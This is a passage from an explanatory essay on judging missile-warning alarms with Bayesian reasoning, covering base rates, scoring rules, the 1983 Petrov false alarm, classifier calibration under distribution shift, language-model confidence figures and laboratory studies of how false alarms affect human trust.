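| Crisis week | 10% | 90% | 10 a year | 34% | 1 in 100 |

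In the first row, the expected number of true alarms in a year is 0.001 × 0.5, or 0.0005, compared with about one false alarm. In the second row, it is 0.00099. Nearly doubling the hit rate nearly doubles the probability of attack after an alarm, but only from about 0.05 to 0.1 per cent. An officer would have good reason to doubt the alarm in either case. Even if the base rate were at the 4.4 per cent limit and the hit rate were 99 per cent, the probability of attack after an alarm would be only about 4 per cent.

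The hit rate, which nobody has been able to measure, hardly affects how an officer should respond to an alarm in peacetime, but it largely determines how far anyone should trust the absence of one. If p is the chance of an attack in a given year and H is the hit rate, the chance that an attack comes that year and the machine misses it is p(1 − H). With p at 1 in 1,000, this is 1 in 2,000 at a hit rate of 50 per cent and 1 in 100,000 at 99 per cent, a fiftyfold difference.

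A crisis changes the calculation because the prior, the probability of attack before the alarm, is much higher. Suppose informed people put it at 10 per cent for a given week, and the system has a hit rate of 90 per cent and gives one false alarm a year, or about 0.019 a week. The expected number of true alarms that week is the prior times the hit rate, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The expected number of false alarms is the probability of no attack times the false alarm rate, 0.9 × 0.019, or about 0.017. The probability of attack given an alarm is therefore 84 per cent. If the crisis makes false alarms ten times as frequent, their expected number rises to 0.17 and the probability falls to 34 per cent. Cutting the hit rate to 50 per cent, with false alarms still at one a year, would lower the probability only from 84 to 74 per cent.

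False alarms may be more likely in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues, in an appendix to their paper, quote Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor could be enough for such an assessment. NORAD also feared that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so an unexplained outage could itself count as a sign of attack.

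Tenfold may even be too low. Barrett and colleagues assume that officers take about three and a half minutes, on average, to resolve a display conference about a possible threat, and there were about 143 of these conferences a year, on average, from 1977 to 1983. They estimate that American leaders would most likely have 3.25 minutes in the case of a submarine-launched missile, if they were prepared to launch on one kind of sensor alone. On these assumptions, about 40 per cent of the conferences, or roughly one a week, would still be unresolved when the time ran out. If officers treated each of those as a sign of attack, an alarm would be almost worthless as evidence.

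Blair's account suggests that a president could also count political tension twice. In Bayes' rule, tension belongs in the prior, but NORAD may have already counted it as one of its two positive indications. If so, a president who hears "high confidence" and then considers how bad relations are will count it again.

### A perfect score for always saying no

Weather forecasters check their probabilities with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible is 1.

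A machine that always gave a zero per cent probability of nuclear missile attack would miss every attack, but if it had made that forecast every week since 1960, its Brier score would be zero, the best possible score. A careful analyst who gave 10 per cent for the worst week of October 1962 would have a penalty of 0.01 for that week, and so would score worse than the machine. The machine would also be perfectly calibrated, since no attack came in any week it rated at zero per cent, and it would never have raised a false alarm.

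Forecasters do best under Brier's formula, on average, when they state what they really believe, but for rare events the advantage is tiny. If the true yearly probability of attack is 1 in 1,000, a forecaster who always gives that figure has an expected penalty of 0.000999 a year, and one who always says zero has an expected penalty of 0.001. The difference is 0.000001. The first forecaster scores better only if an attack comes, and even in that year the penalties would be 0.998 and 1.

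Other scores do not solve the problem. Any score that rewards giving high probability to what actually happened will favour "no attack" as long as no attack has happened. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so a machine that always gives an attack zero probability would receive that penalty if an attack happened. Before any attack, the logarithmic score would also rank that machine first.

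An excellent Brier score for launch detection would be evidence of skill at that task. But if a developer published an excellent score for recognising nuclear attacks, based only on the real record, a machine with no skill could match or beat it.

### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

The record cannot supply all the numbers, so someone has to choose the rest. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford engineer who studies risk, has worked on this problem since the 1980s. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) built a reliability model of the American command system. They reasoned that the best policy for responding to an attack depends partly on how reliable the warning information is.

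Ten years later, in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) applied Bayesian reasoning to the signals themselves. They define probability as a degree of belief, so they can assign one to an event that has never happened. They separate uncertainty about the world (whether there is an attack and whether the sensor will signal it) from uncertainty about the probabilities. With so little evidence, they write, the figures "may be fuzzy". They wanted to handle that fuzziness without breaking the rules of probability, and to work out how much it should matter to a decision that could start a nuclear war by accident.

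The standard Bayesian method is to spread belief over the possible values of an uncertain number and average over them. In the crisis week example, suppose an officer thinks the machine is equally likely to raise one false alarm a year or ten. The probability that an alarm is real is 84 per cent at the lower rate and 34 per cent at the higher. The correct overall probability is 49 per cent, not the simple average of 59, because the alarm is also evidence about the machine. A machine with more false alarms is more likely to have raised one this week, so once the alarm sounds, the probability that the officer has the worse machine rises from 50 to 71 per cent.

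An officer who knew for certain that the rate was 5.5 false alarms a year would also get 49 per cent, but would have different options from the officer who doesn't know which machine it is, who could learn something by finding out. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) makes this distinction between uncertainty that comes from chance and uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge. When knowledge is lacking, it may be worth gathering more information before deciding, if there is time. There will hardly ever be time during a missile warning, so the research would have to be done years earlier.

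Barrett and colleagues estimated the probability that leaders would launch in response to a mistaken warning at the highest level. They began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the n past warnings of this kind, none of which had led to a launch. The result is the distribution f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, whose average is 1/(n + 2). For calm periods they had one case, from 1995, when Russian warning systems gave signs that a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a submarine-launched missile and Russia's leaders decided not to retaliate. With n = 1, the average is one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so the average is one in two.

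These alarming numbers come mostly from the starting assumption. The same method would put a nuclear warning machine's hit rate at 50 per cent, because there would be no data to move the estimate from its starting value. Barrett and colleagues point out another odd effect of the method. In their model, a lower rate of false alarms raises the estimated chance that each one will reach the highest level, because there are fewer past cases to show that officers normally stop them. The model's final estimate for inadvertent nuclear war has a median of 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Barrett and colleagues sensibly advise readers to give the ranges more weight than any single figure.

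Skipping the averaging and using a deliberately cautious false-positive rate, such as the rule of three's upper limit, can make a real alarm easier to dismiss. Winkler, Smith and Fryback's *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002) shows this with a case from Smith's family. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. About 1 baby in 250,000 had the disorder. The rule of three put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000, and with that figure Bayes' rule gave less than a 2 per cent chance that Casey was ill. With a false-positive rate of zero, which matched the programme's experience so far, the answer was 100 per cent. Smith and his colleagues consulted medical experts, settled on a rate of 1 in 14,000, and got 5.3 per cent.

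Missile warning has the same difficulty, but either error has worse consequences. An analyst who assumes the highest base rate that the record allows is less likely to dismiss a real attack, but more likely to help start a war over a false warning. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that when analysts combine several upper limits, the result is more pessimistic than the 5 per cent level they intended. Winkler and colleagues instead recommend being "candid", which means using everything known about the problem and reporting the whole range of belief.

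### Pearl Harbor and the decision to warn

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, ask when an intelligence analyst who has seen worrying signals should alert a superior. Waiting will bring better evidence but leave less time to respond.

In their model, the analyst first states probabilities for things that should stay fixed during the crisis, such as the enemy's target. The analyst also describes how the crisis might move from one stage to the next, which the model uses to calculate how soon an attack could come. As signals arrive, the model updates the probability of each stage and the credibility of the sources. It then compares the losses an alert would cause with the expected loss from alerting too late. If the best time to alert is now, the analyst should issue the alert. Otherwise, the analyst should wait for the next signal and repeat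 the calculation.

Blum and Paté-Cornell treated radio silence as a signal in their analysis of the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 7 December 1941. American stations last picked up radio signals from the Japanese carriers on 26 November, and naval intelligence took the silence that followed to mean that the carriers were in their home ports. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence at 80 per cent if the fleet was in home waters or crossing the open Pacific, but at 20 per cent if it was near the Japanese-held islands to the south, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. Each further half-day of silence therefore made it slightly more probable that the fleet was heading for Oahu.

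An empty warning screen is evidence against an attack only to the extent that the machine would have raised an alarm during a real one. The absence of an alarm divides the odds of an attack by about 100 if the machine detects 99 per cent of attacks, but only halves them if it detects 50 per cent.

An attack on Pearl Harbor never became likely in the model. The starting probabilities were 85.5 per cent for an attack on Manila Bay and 9.5 per cent for one on Oahu, and on 6 December the probability of an attack on Oahu within a week was still only 2.5 per cent. Yet the model recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when that probability was too small to show up on the graph. The model's inputs put the loss from a surprise strike on Oahu at 100,000 times the loss from an alert, which might mean sending the fleet to sea, so a probability of roughly 1 in 100,000 was enough to justify an alert.

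Blum and Paté-Cornell's analysis of Pearl Harbor shows that issuing a warning can be right even when an attack is improbable, but it is weak evidence that their model would have saved the fleet. They found no documents that gave the relative costs, and they admit that their estimates rest only on their own sense of history. They also made those estimates knowing what happened on 7 December. They acknowledge that the model cannot detect wrong starting probabilities and can warn only of attacks that someone has already imagined.

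The model's assumption that the crisis will end in an attack is more troublesome for nuclear warning. It means that "no alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". That was reasonable in November 1941, when American commanders thought war with Japan was inevitable. In nuclear warning, however, every alert so far has been false, and an attack may never come. An analyst who used the 100,000 to 1 ratio without changing this assumption would underestimate the harm from repeated alerts. A nuclear launch also doesn't count as an alert in this sense, because nobody can call the missiles back.

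### Are the priors arbitrary?

A critic could object that these calculations merely present opinion as calculation, and the objection has some merit. Suppose two officers see the same alarm in a quiet year, from a system that gives one false alarm a year and detects 90 per cent of real attacks. Before the alarm, one officer put the yearly probability of attack at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. After it, they should put the probability that the alarm is real at about 0.9 per cent and 0.009 per cent, so their estimates still differ by a factor of about 100.

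There is no neutral prior to settle the argument. Winkler and colleagues show that the usual candidates give very different estimates when an event has never happened. Applied to 66 years without an attack, a prior that treats every probability as equally likely gives an average yearly probability of 1 in 68. A common alternative, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 1 in 134. A third gives zero, and an officer who started from zero would have to keep believing there was no attack whatever the sensors detected. Before any data, the first two also give an even chance that the yearly probability of attack is above 50 per cent, which nobody believes.

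Bayesians reply that a prior is unavoidable. An officer who dismisses an alarm in June 1980 because the Soviet Union has no reason to attack is using one, and writing it down lets other people challenge it. An appendix published by the National Academies explains that frequency-based risk analysis suits systems such as aircraft and reactors, whose parts have failed often enough to provide plenty of data. Bayesians add that subjective probabilities are still constrained, because they correspond to the bets a person would accept, and those bets have to be consistent with each other.

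In their Pearl Harbor study, Blum and Paté-Cornell calculated that the beliefs they had drawn from the papers of American commanders and their staffs implied a probability of more than 94 per cent that the Japanese carriers would attack American forces. Yet analysts at the time kept naming Thailand, Malaya or the Dutch East Indies as the likeliest targets. Writing down the probabilities might have shown them that their conclusions did not follow from their own premises. But checking for consistency would not have established whether the premises were true, and people are poor judges of how sure to be. Scouras notes that they do badly when asked for a range that they are 90 per cent confident contains the right answer.

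The Bayesians' best argument is that evidence brings people with different priors closer to agreement. In the crisis week, with one false alarm a year and a hit rate of 90 per cent, an infrared alarm would move an officer with a prior of 1 per cent to 32 per cent, and an officer with a prior of 10 per cent to 84. Suppose radar then confirms the attack. If it would do so in 90 per cent of real attacks, and by mistake in only one in a hundred false alarms, for reasons unconnected with the satellites, the officers move to 98 and 99.8 per cent, and their original disagreement hardly matters.

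## What a machine's confidence figure means when its attacks were simulated

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's infrared missile-warning satellites. A siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. Within minutes the system had reported five American missiles, and its message had changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov had no radar confirmation of the alarm.

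Oko attached a reliability rating to its report. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that the rating was "highest". He told TIME much the same in 2015, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Petrov himself put the chance that the attack was real at 50-50.

### What Petrov had to go on

Oko was new, and its satellites and software had a history of problems. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that it began limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive package to destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites were destroyed this way before engineers removed the packages in 1983.

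In his own account, Petrov gave three reasons for doubting the alarm, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, even in that tense autumn. He expected a real attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and that the new system's reliability was still in question. The first reason is a low prior. The other two concern the alarm itself, since a warning of five missiles would be strange in a real attack but fairly ordinary from a faulty new machine.

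Petrov also had some direct evidence. An algorithm had raised the alarm, but operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no launch. *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015), an Associated Press interview, reports that ground radar did not confirm the launch and that Petrov considered radar more reliable than the satellites.

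The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes of warning, and that the satellites might extend this to 30. So for roughly the first 15 minutes, the radars would have detected nothing whether or not missiles were coming. Petrov told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he realised that nothing had happened.

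Stanislav Petrov's oddest reason for doubting the alert was that it had passed every check. He told the BBC that a target had to pass "28 or 29 security levels" before the system reported it, and that he was not sure anything could pass them all under those circumstances. This could be hindsight, but it is sensible. If real launches tend to produce slightly messy data, a signal that passes every check may come from something the checks were not designed for.

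The "highest" rating, the number of checks and the 50-50 estimate all rest on what Petrov remembered decades later. Podvig warns that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent. Petrov's interviews also conflict. In 2015 he told TIME that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war, but he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about that. There is better evidence for the weakness of the early satellites and for the software fault, which the commander of Soviet missile-warning forces described in print in 1993.

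Petrov probably did not save the world single-handedly. The BBC says Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if he had confirmed the attack, but Podvig thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. The first alarm apparently went automatically through two more command centres to the General Staff. Even if the General Staff had believed it, Soviet leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general who specialises in Russia's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for the radars.

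The gap between the system's "highest" rating and Petrov's 50-50 estimate matters more to the question of trust than how close war came. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, so the rating was apparently what the system was supposed to produce from its data.

### How a classifier produces a score

Nobody outside the programme seems to know how Oko arrived at "highest". If Petrov was right about the checks, the word may have meant only that the signal had passed them all. A modern machine would more likely give a number, and what that number can mean depends on how the machine calculates it.

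A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here "attack" and "no attack". For each warning it receives measurements such as the number of plumes, their brightness and their direction. A simple classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, z. (A neural network does the same after many layers of intermediate calculation.) It then turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

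s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 4.6 gives 0.99, and a total of −4.6 gives 0.01.

During training, the software goes through examples with known answers and adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score the classifier gave to the right answer. If the classifier gives a real attack an attack score of 0.99, the penalty is 0.01. If it gives a harmless launch the same attack score, the penalty is 4.6. If 100 training examples look alike to the classifier and 70 of them are attacks, an attack score of 0.70 minimises the total penalty on those examples.

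A well-trained classifier's score estimates the share of attacks among similar cases in its training data. How well it estimates the probability of an attack tonight depends on how closely tonight's situation resembles that data, which the classifier's designers put together.

### Testing whether the scores are calibrated

Let Y be 1 if a case is an attack and 0 if it is not, and let S be the machine's score. The machine has calibrated confidence if

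P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every score s that it gives, so that 80 per cent of the cases scoring 0.8 are attacks. The definition always refers to some population of cases, and a machine can be calibrated for one population and badly wrong for another.

Testers check this with a reliability diagram. They run the machine on cases it did not train on, sort the cases into bins by score, and plot each bin's average score against the share of its cases that were attacks. A calibrated machine's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. The table gives invented results for a warning classifier tested on 1,000 cases, half of them simulated attacks.

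| Average score in the bin | Test cases | Simulated attacks | Share of attacks in the test | Share of attacks among real warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 48 | 48% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 88% | 0% |

In the first row, the average score matches the share of cases that were attacks. The two-point gap in the second row means little, because with 100 cases and a true share of 50 per cent, chance alone would produce anything from about 40 to 60 attacks. The third row shows overconfidence, since only 88 per cent of the cases that averaged 0.95 were attacks. Testers often summarise the diagram as the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a bin's mean score and its share of attacks, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Here it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.07, or about 3.7 percentage points.

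The last column shows what testers would find if they used real warnings instead. Every share is zero, whatever the machine's score, so every point lies along the bottom of the diagram.

The record of real false alarms can still reveal an overconfident machine. The six American threat assessment conferences of 1977 to 1983 were all false alarms. If a classifier had given each a score of 0.9, and that score were calibrated, the chance of all six being false alarms would have been 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Testers could safely conclude that the score was too high. But no number of false alarms can show that a score of 0.9 is right, because that would take a set of cases of which about nine in ten were real attacks.

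Simulated attacks fill the gap in the test, but they also change the question. The fourth column gives the probability that a case is a simulated attack, given its score, in a test set that is half simulated attacks. (How realistic such simulations can be is a separate matter.)

Where real examples of both kinds exist, miscalibration is often easy to repair. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that neural networks were often badly overconfident at recognising images. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every total z by a single constant, which pulls the scores towards the middle. Testers choose the constant that works best on a fresh set of labelled cases. In many of the paper's experiments, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to one or two percentage points. A warning team could use the same method, but it would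 have to choose the constant using simulated attacks, so the machine's confidence would be calibrated to simulations rather than to real attacks.

### What 0.99 becomes at the real base rate

Designers have a good reason to use attacks for half the training examples. If only one example in a million were an attack, a classifier could be almost perfectly accurate by never predicting one, and it would learn very little about what an attack looks like. But training on half attacks builds into the scores the assumption that half of all warnings are real.

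Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker gave a correction in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). It follows from Bayes' rule. Let t be the share of attacks in the training data and q the real base rate among the cases that the machine assesses. Then

corrected odds = s/(1 − s) × (1 − t)/t × q/(1 − q)

The first factor turns the score into odds. The second removes the training data's base rate, leaving only the strength of the evidence. The third applies the real base rate.

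If a classifier whose training data were half attacks gives a score of 0.99, the odds of an attack are 99 to 1 at the training base rate. Because attacks and non-attacks were equally common in training, the correction is to multiply these odds by the real odds of an attack. If the real base rate is one in a million, the corrected odds are about 99 to a million, and the probability of attack is about 0.01 per cent.

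One in a million is a reasonable base rate for attack per assessment. Around 1980, NORAD held about 2,500 routine display conferences a year. If the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a machine had scored each conference, the base rate would have been about 1 in 2.5 million per assessment. It would be even lower for a machine that scored every track.

| Score at a training share of one half | Base rate of 1 in a million | Base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Base rate of 1 in 10 |
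|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01% | 9% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 50% | 99.1% |
| 0.999999 | 50% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

An officer who reads "99 per cent" on a screen therefore needs to know which base rate the figure assumes. If the manufacturer has not corrected the score for the rarity of attacks, the actual probability of an attack could be anywhere from about 0.01 per cent to 92 per cent, depending on which base rate in the table applies. If the manufacturer has corrected it, an officer who discounts it again will dismiss real attacks.

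At a base rate of one in a million, the machine must give a score of 0.999999 before an attack is as likely as not. For that score to be justified, no more than one harmless case in a million can score that high, even if every real attack does. By the rule of three, testers would need to see about three million harmless cases, none of them scoring that high, to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is low enough. American operators track 6,500 potential missile events a month, so this would take 38 years, and the software could not change during that time.

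The correction is only arithmetic, but it requires three things. The scores must be calibrated on the training mix, someone must supply q, and only the proportions of attacks and non-attacks may differ between training and use. The third requirement means that attacks and non-attacks must each look the same in training as in use. This is plausible for harmless launches, because the training examples can be recordings of real ones. For attacks, it means that the data from a real attack must look just like the data from a simulated one, which nobody can check.

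Saerens and colleagues also offered a way to estimate an unknown q. The software starts with the training share, corrects all the scores in a batch of new cases, takes their average as a better estimate of q, and repeats until the estimate settles. This can work well for a common disease in a new hospital. In a peacetime warning record, the estimate would fall towards zero, or stop at some small value because a few false alarms resemble attacks. Either figure would estimate the share of past warnings that were attacks, which is already known and is not the prior that an officer needs in a crisis.

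### Sunlight at the equinox

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A changed base rate is the mildest kind because a formula can correct it. Shift is harder to correct when the inputs themselves look different. The Oko alarm is an example, although its software long predated modern machine learning.

Oko's designers knew that sunlight reflecting off clouds could look like a rocket plume. They put the satellites in long elliptical orbits from which they viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, at the edge of the visible Earth. From that angle, a rising missile stood out against black space. Sunlight reflected from low altitudes had to travel a long way through the atmosphere, which absorbed much of it at the wavelengths the sensors used.

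On 26 September, a few days after the autumnal equinox, the satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit. Forden and colleagues calculate that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a main missile field, would have continued to the sun just as the alarm went off. They guess that high clouds above Malmstrom acted like mirrors. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment they could have reflected it straight at the sensor, and they were too high for the atmosphere to absorb much of it. The angle the designers had chosen to suppress reflections made this one far stronger. As more clouds caught the light, the system reported more launches.

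They present this as a reconstruction, and it fits the Soviet commission's reported finding that software misread the signal in difficult lighting. The date fits too, since this was the first autumnal equinox after the Soviet military formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, although the system must have been in limited operation, with fewer satellites, during earlier ones.

A reliability rating based on the first nine months of full service could have been perfectly accurate for those months and still useless that night, because calibration is an average over a population of cases, and a kind of case missing from that population does not affect the average.

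A classifier's score can rise as a case gets stranger. Take a classifier with one measurement, brightness, and let z be the brightness minus 5. A typical plume has a brightness of 10, so z is 5 and the score is 0.993. A reflection twice as bright as any plume has a brightness of 20, so z is 15 and the score is 0.9999997. A person might think that a signal brighter than any known rocket was probably not a rocket, just as Petrov was suspicious of an alert that was too strong. The classifier gives it a higher score because it has only learned that brighter means more like an attack.

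Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (2019) that if someone keeps scaling up almost any input to a ReLU network, a very common type of neural network, the network's confidence in some category approaches 100 per cent. Real sensors limit how large an input can get, so the theorem does not show how often this would happen in practice.

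Experiments with milder shifts support the same conclusion. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues trained classifiers by several methods and tested them on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other damage. Accuracy fell, as expected, but calibration also got worse. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images but much less well on damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of separately trained networks limited the deterioration most, but didn't prevent it.

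### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard is a second program that flags inputs unlike the training data. Some of these detectors flag inputs that receive low confidence scores from the classifier itself. Others measure how far the input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation. For the one-measurement classifier above, a rule that flagged any brightness above 12 would have caught the reflection.

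These detectors are useful against shifts that show up in what they measure, such as a failing sensor or a bright new kind of glare. But Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the two common approaches have a basic flaw. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs keeps the features that distinguish them and may ignore the rest, so it can confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture has some of those features. Low confidence can also mean that a familiar case is borderline. On this view, better tuning will not solve the problem, because the classifier never learned to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

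A detector of unfamiliar data cannot flag a launch whose measurements are familiar but whose purpose is new. The first missile an enemy fires in a war may have the same plume and path as the last ten it tested, and the detector would correctly classify the data as normal.

A real attack would probably also be unfamiliar to the machine, because every attack in its training data was simulated and the first real one would differ from them in ways nobody has seen. A good detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag it, just as it should have flagged the sunlight mistaken for missiles in 1983. An officer who sees the flag has reason to put less weight on the machine's score, but can't tell from the flag whether the score is too high or too low. If the designers make the machine lower its score whenever an input is flagged, they protect against false alarms from unfamiliar causes but make the machine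 more likely to miss an unfamiliar attack.

Flags also take time to review. A detector that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary inputs would produce about 65 flags a month from 6,500 events, nearly all unnecessary.

The Soviet Union's remedy in 1984 was more robust. According to Forden and colleagues, it apparently began keeping a warning satellite in a different kind of orbit, over the Atlantic, so that two satellites watched the American missile fields from very different angles and the sun could not blind both in the same way at once. Engineers also changed the software to filter out such reflections, but the second viewpoint would have helped even against reflections they had not anticipated.

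### When a language model states its confidence

A machine that reads intelligence reports as well as sensor data would probably include a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Its confidence can take two forms. The first is the probability it assigns internally to each possible next word, which a tester can read off when the model answers a multiple-choice question. The second is the figure it writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates this figure the same way it generates any other text, and a reader needs a record of its past answers to know whether the figure means anything.

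The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with how often those answers were correct. On multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error was below one percentage point after the model's initial training on text. It rose to about seven points after further training turned the model into the helpful assistant that users get.

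The confidence figures that language models write in their answers have usually been worse. Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), found that models tended to be overconfident, and that most of their figures were multiples of five between 80 and 100 per cent. They suggested that the models were imitating the way people talk about confidence.

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a confidence figure with each answer. GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model of the time, got fewer than 3 per cent of the questions right and had a calibration error of 89 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which worked through problems at length before answering, got 8 per cent right with a calibration error of 83 per cent. Both models would look better on ordinary questions, because the exam kept only questions that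 leading models had failed. That selection makes the results relevant here, since a model that is roughly calibrated on everyday questions can be far too confident on questions chosen for their difficulty, and it gets no signal that the questions have changed.

Forecasts of real events are a closer comparison. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Nel gave five leading models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were resolved only after the models had been trained. All five were overconfident. The best calibrated had an expected calibration error of 12 percentage points and the worst nearly 40. Only one model got a better Brier score than it would have by always forecasting the overall base rate. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the exact figures are out of date.

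Other results from the same year were better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions about future events. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The models had been improving steadily, and the gap may well have narrowed or closed since. The two studies used different questions and gave the models different help, so they do not really contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model's calibration depends heavily on what people ask it and how they ask.

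These tests provide little evidence about very rare events. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes a system that searched for news before it forecast. Overall, it was nearly as accurate as the crowd of human forecasters, but it did worse on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, probably because it seldom gave very low probabilities. If a model states its confidence only in multiples of 5 per cent, its lowest figure above zero is 50,000 times too high for a one-in-a-million event.

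The correction for a changed base rate does not help with a language model either, because it needs t, the share of attacks in the training data. A classifier's designers know t because they chose it. A language model learned about nuclear attack from novels, war games, histories of false alarms and many other sources, and nobody can say what base rate it learned from them.

Testing the low figures would take far more questions than anyone has asked. If a perfectly calibrated model gave a probability of 0.1 per cent to each of 10,000 independent events, about ten would happen, but the number could easily be four or seventeen by chance. The Brier score would hardly help, because even large errors in probabilities this low barely change it.

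## How officers and leaders adjust their trust to false alarms, exercises and silence

An officer has to decide how far to believe a warning machine, whatever figure it gives, and will do so largely from memories of false alarms, exercises and a great deal of silence on earlier shifts. Psychologists have studied how such experience changes trust, mostly in laboratories, where they can choose how often a machine errs and whether it raises false alarms or misses real threats.

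### What false alarms and misses do to trust

Some of the clearest numbers come from Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if its value left a permitted range. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had been right.

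One group worked without help. The others had an automatic aid that gave a spoken warning when it detected a fault in the gauge. One group's aid was perfect. Another group's aid caught all 40 faults but raised 32 false alarms. The last group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Followed a true alert | Followed a false alert | Accepted a correct silence | Accepted a silence during a fault | Time to respond to a true alert |
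|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | none occurred | 93% | none occurred | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | none occurred | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 100% | none occurred | 82% | 5% | 0.37 s |

False alarms lowered compliance. The students still followed most true alerts, but they took four times as long to respond as those with a perfect aid. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Misses lowered trust in the aid's silence but did not affect compliance. Students who knew that their aid missed faults caught 95 per cent of the ones it missed.

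False alarms also lowered trust in silence. This is harder to explain, because an aid that never misses a fault gives its user no reason to watch the gauge while it is quiet. Students whose aid gave false alarms seem to have watched the gauge anyway. In the seconds before any fault or alert, their average joystick error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. The error was 182 for students whose aid missed faults, but the gap between 182 and 243 could be chance. Earlier studies of pilots flying simulated drones had produced similar evidence, but the aid in those studies typically made only two or three errors of one kind, too few for a firm conclusion.

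Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found a similar pattern in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, using an aid that produced both false alarms and misses. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before most images they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The experimenters measured how far each cue shifted a student's willingness to report a threat, compared with trials without cues. Raising the share of correct green cues from 75 to 95 per cent made no measurable difference to how students treated the red ones. But when a quarter of the red cues were wrong, students gave the green ones no weight, although 90 per cent of the green ones were right. When only 5 per cent of the red cues were wrong, students trusted the green ones.

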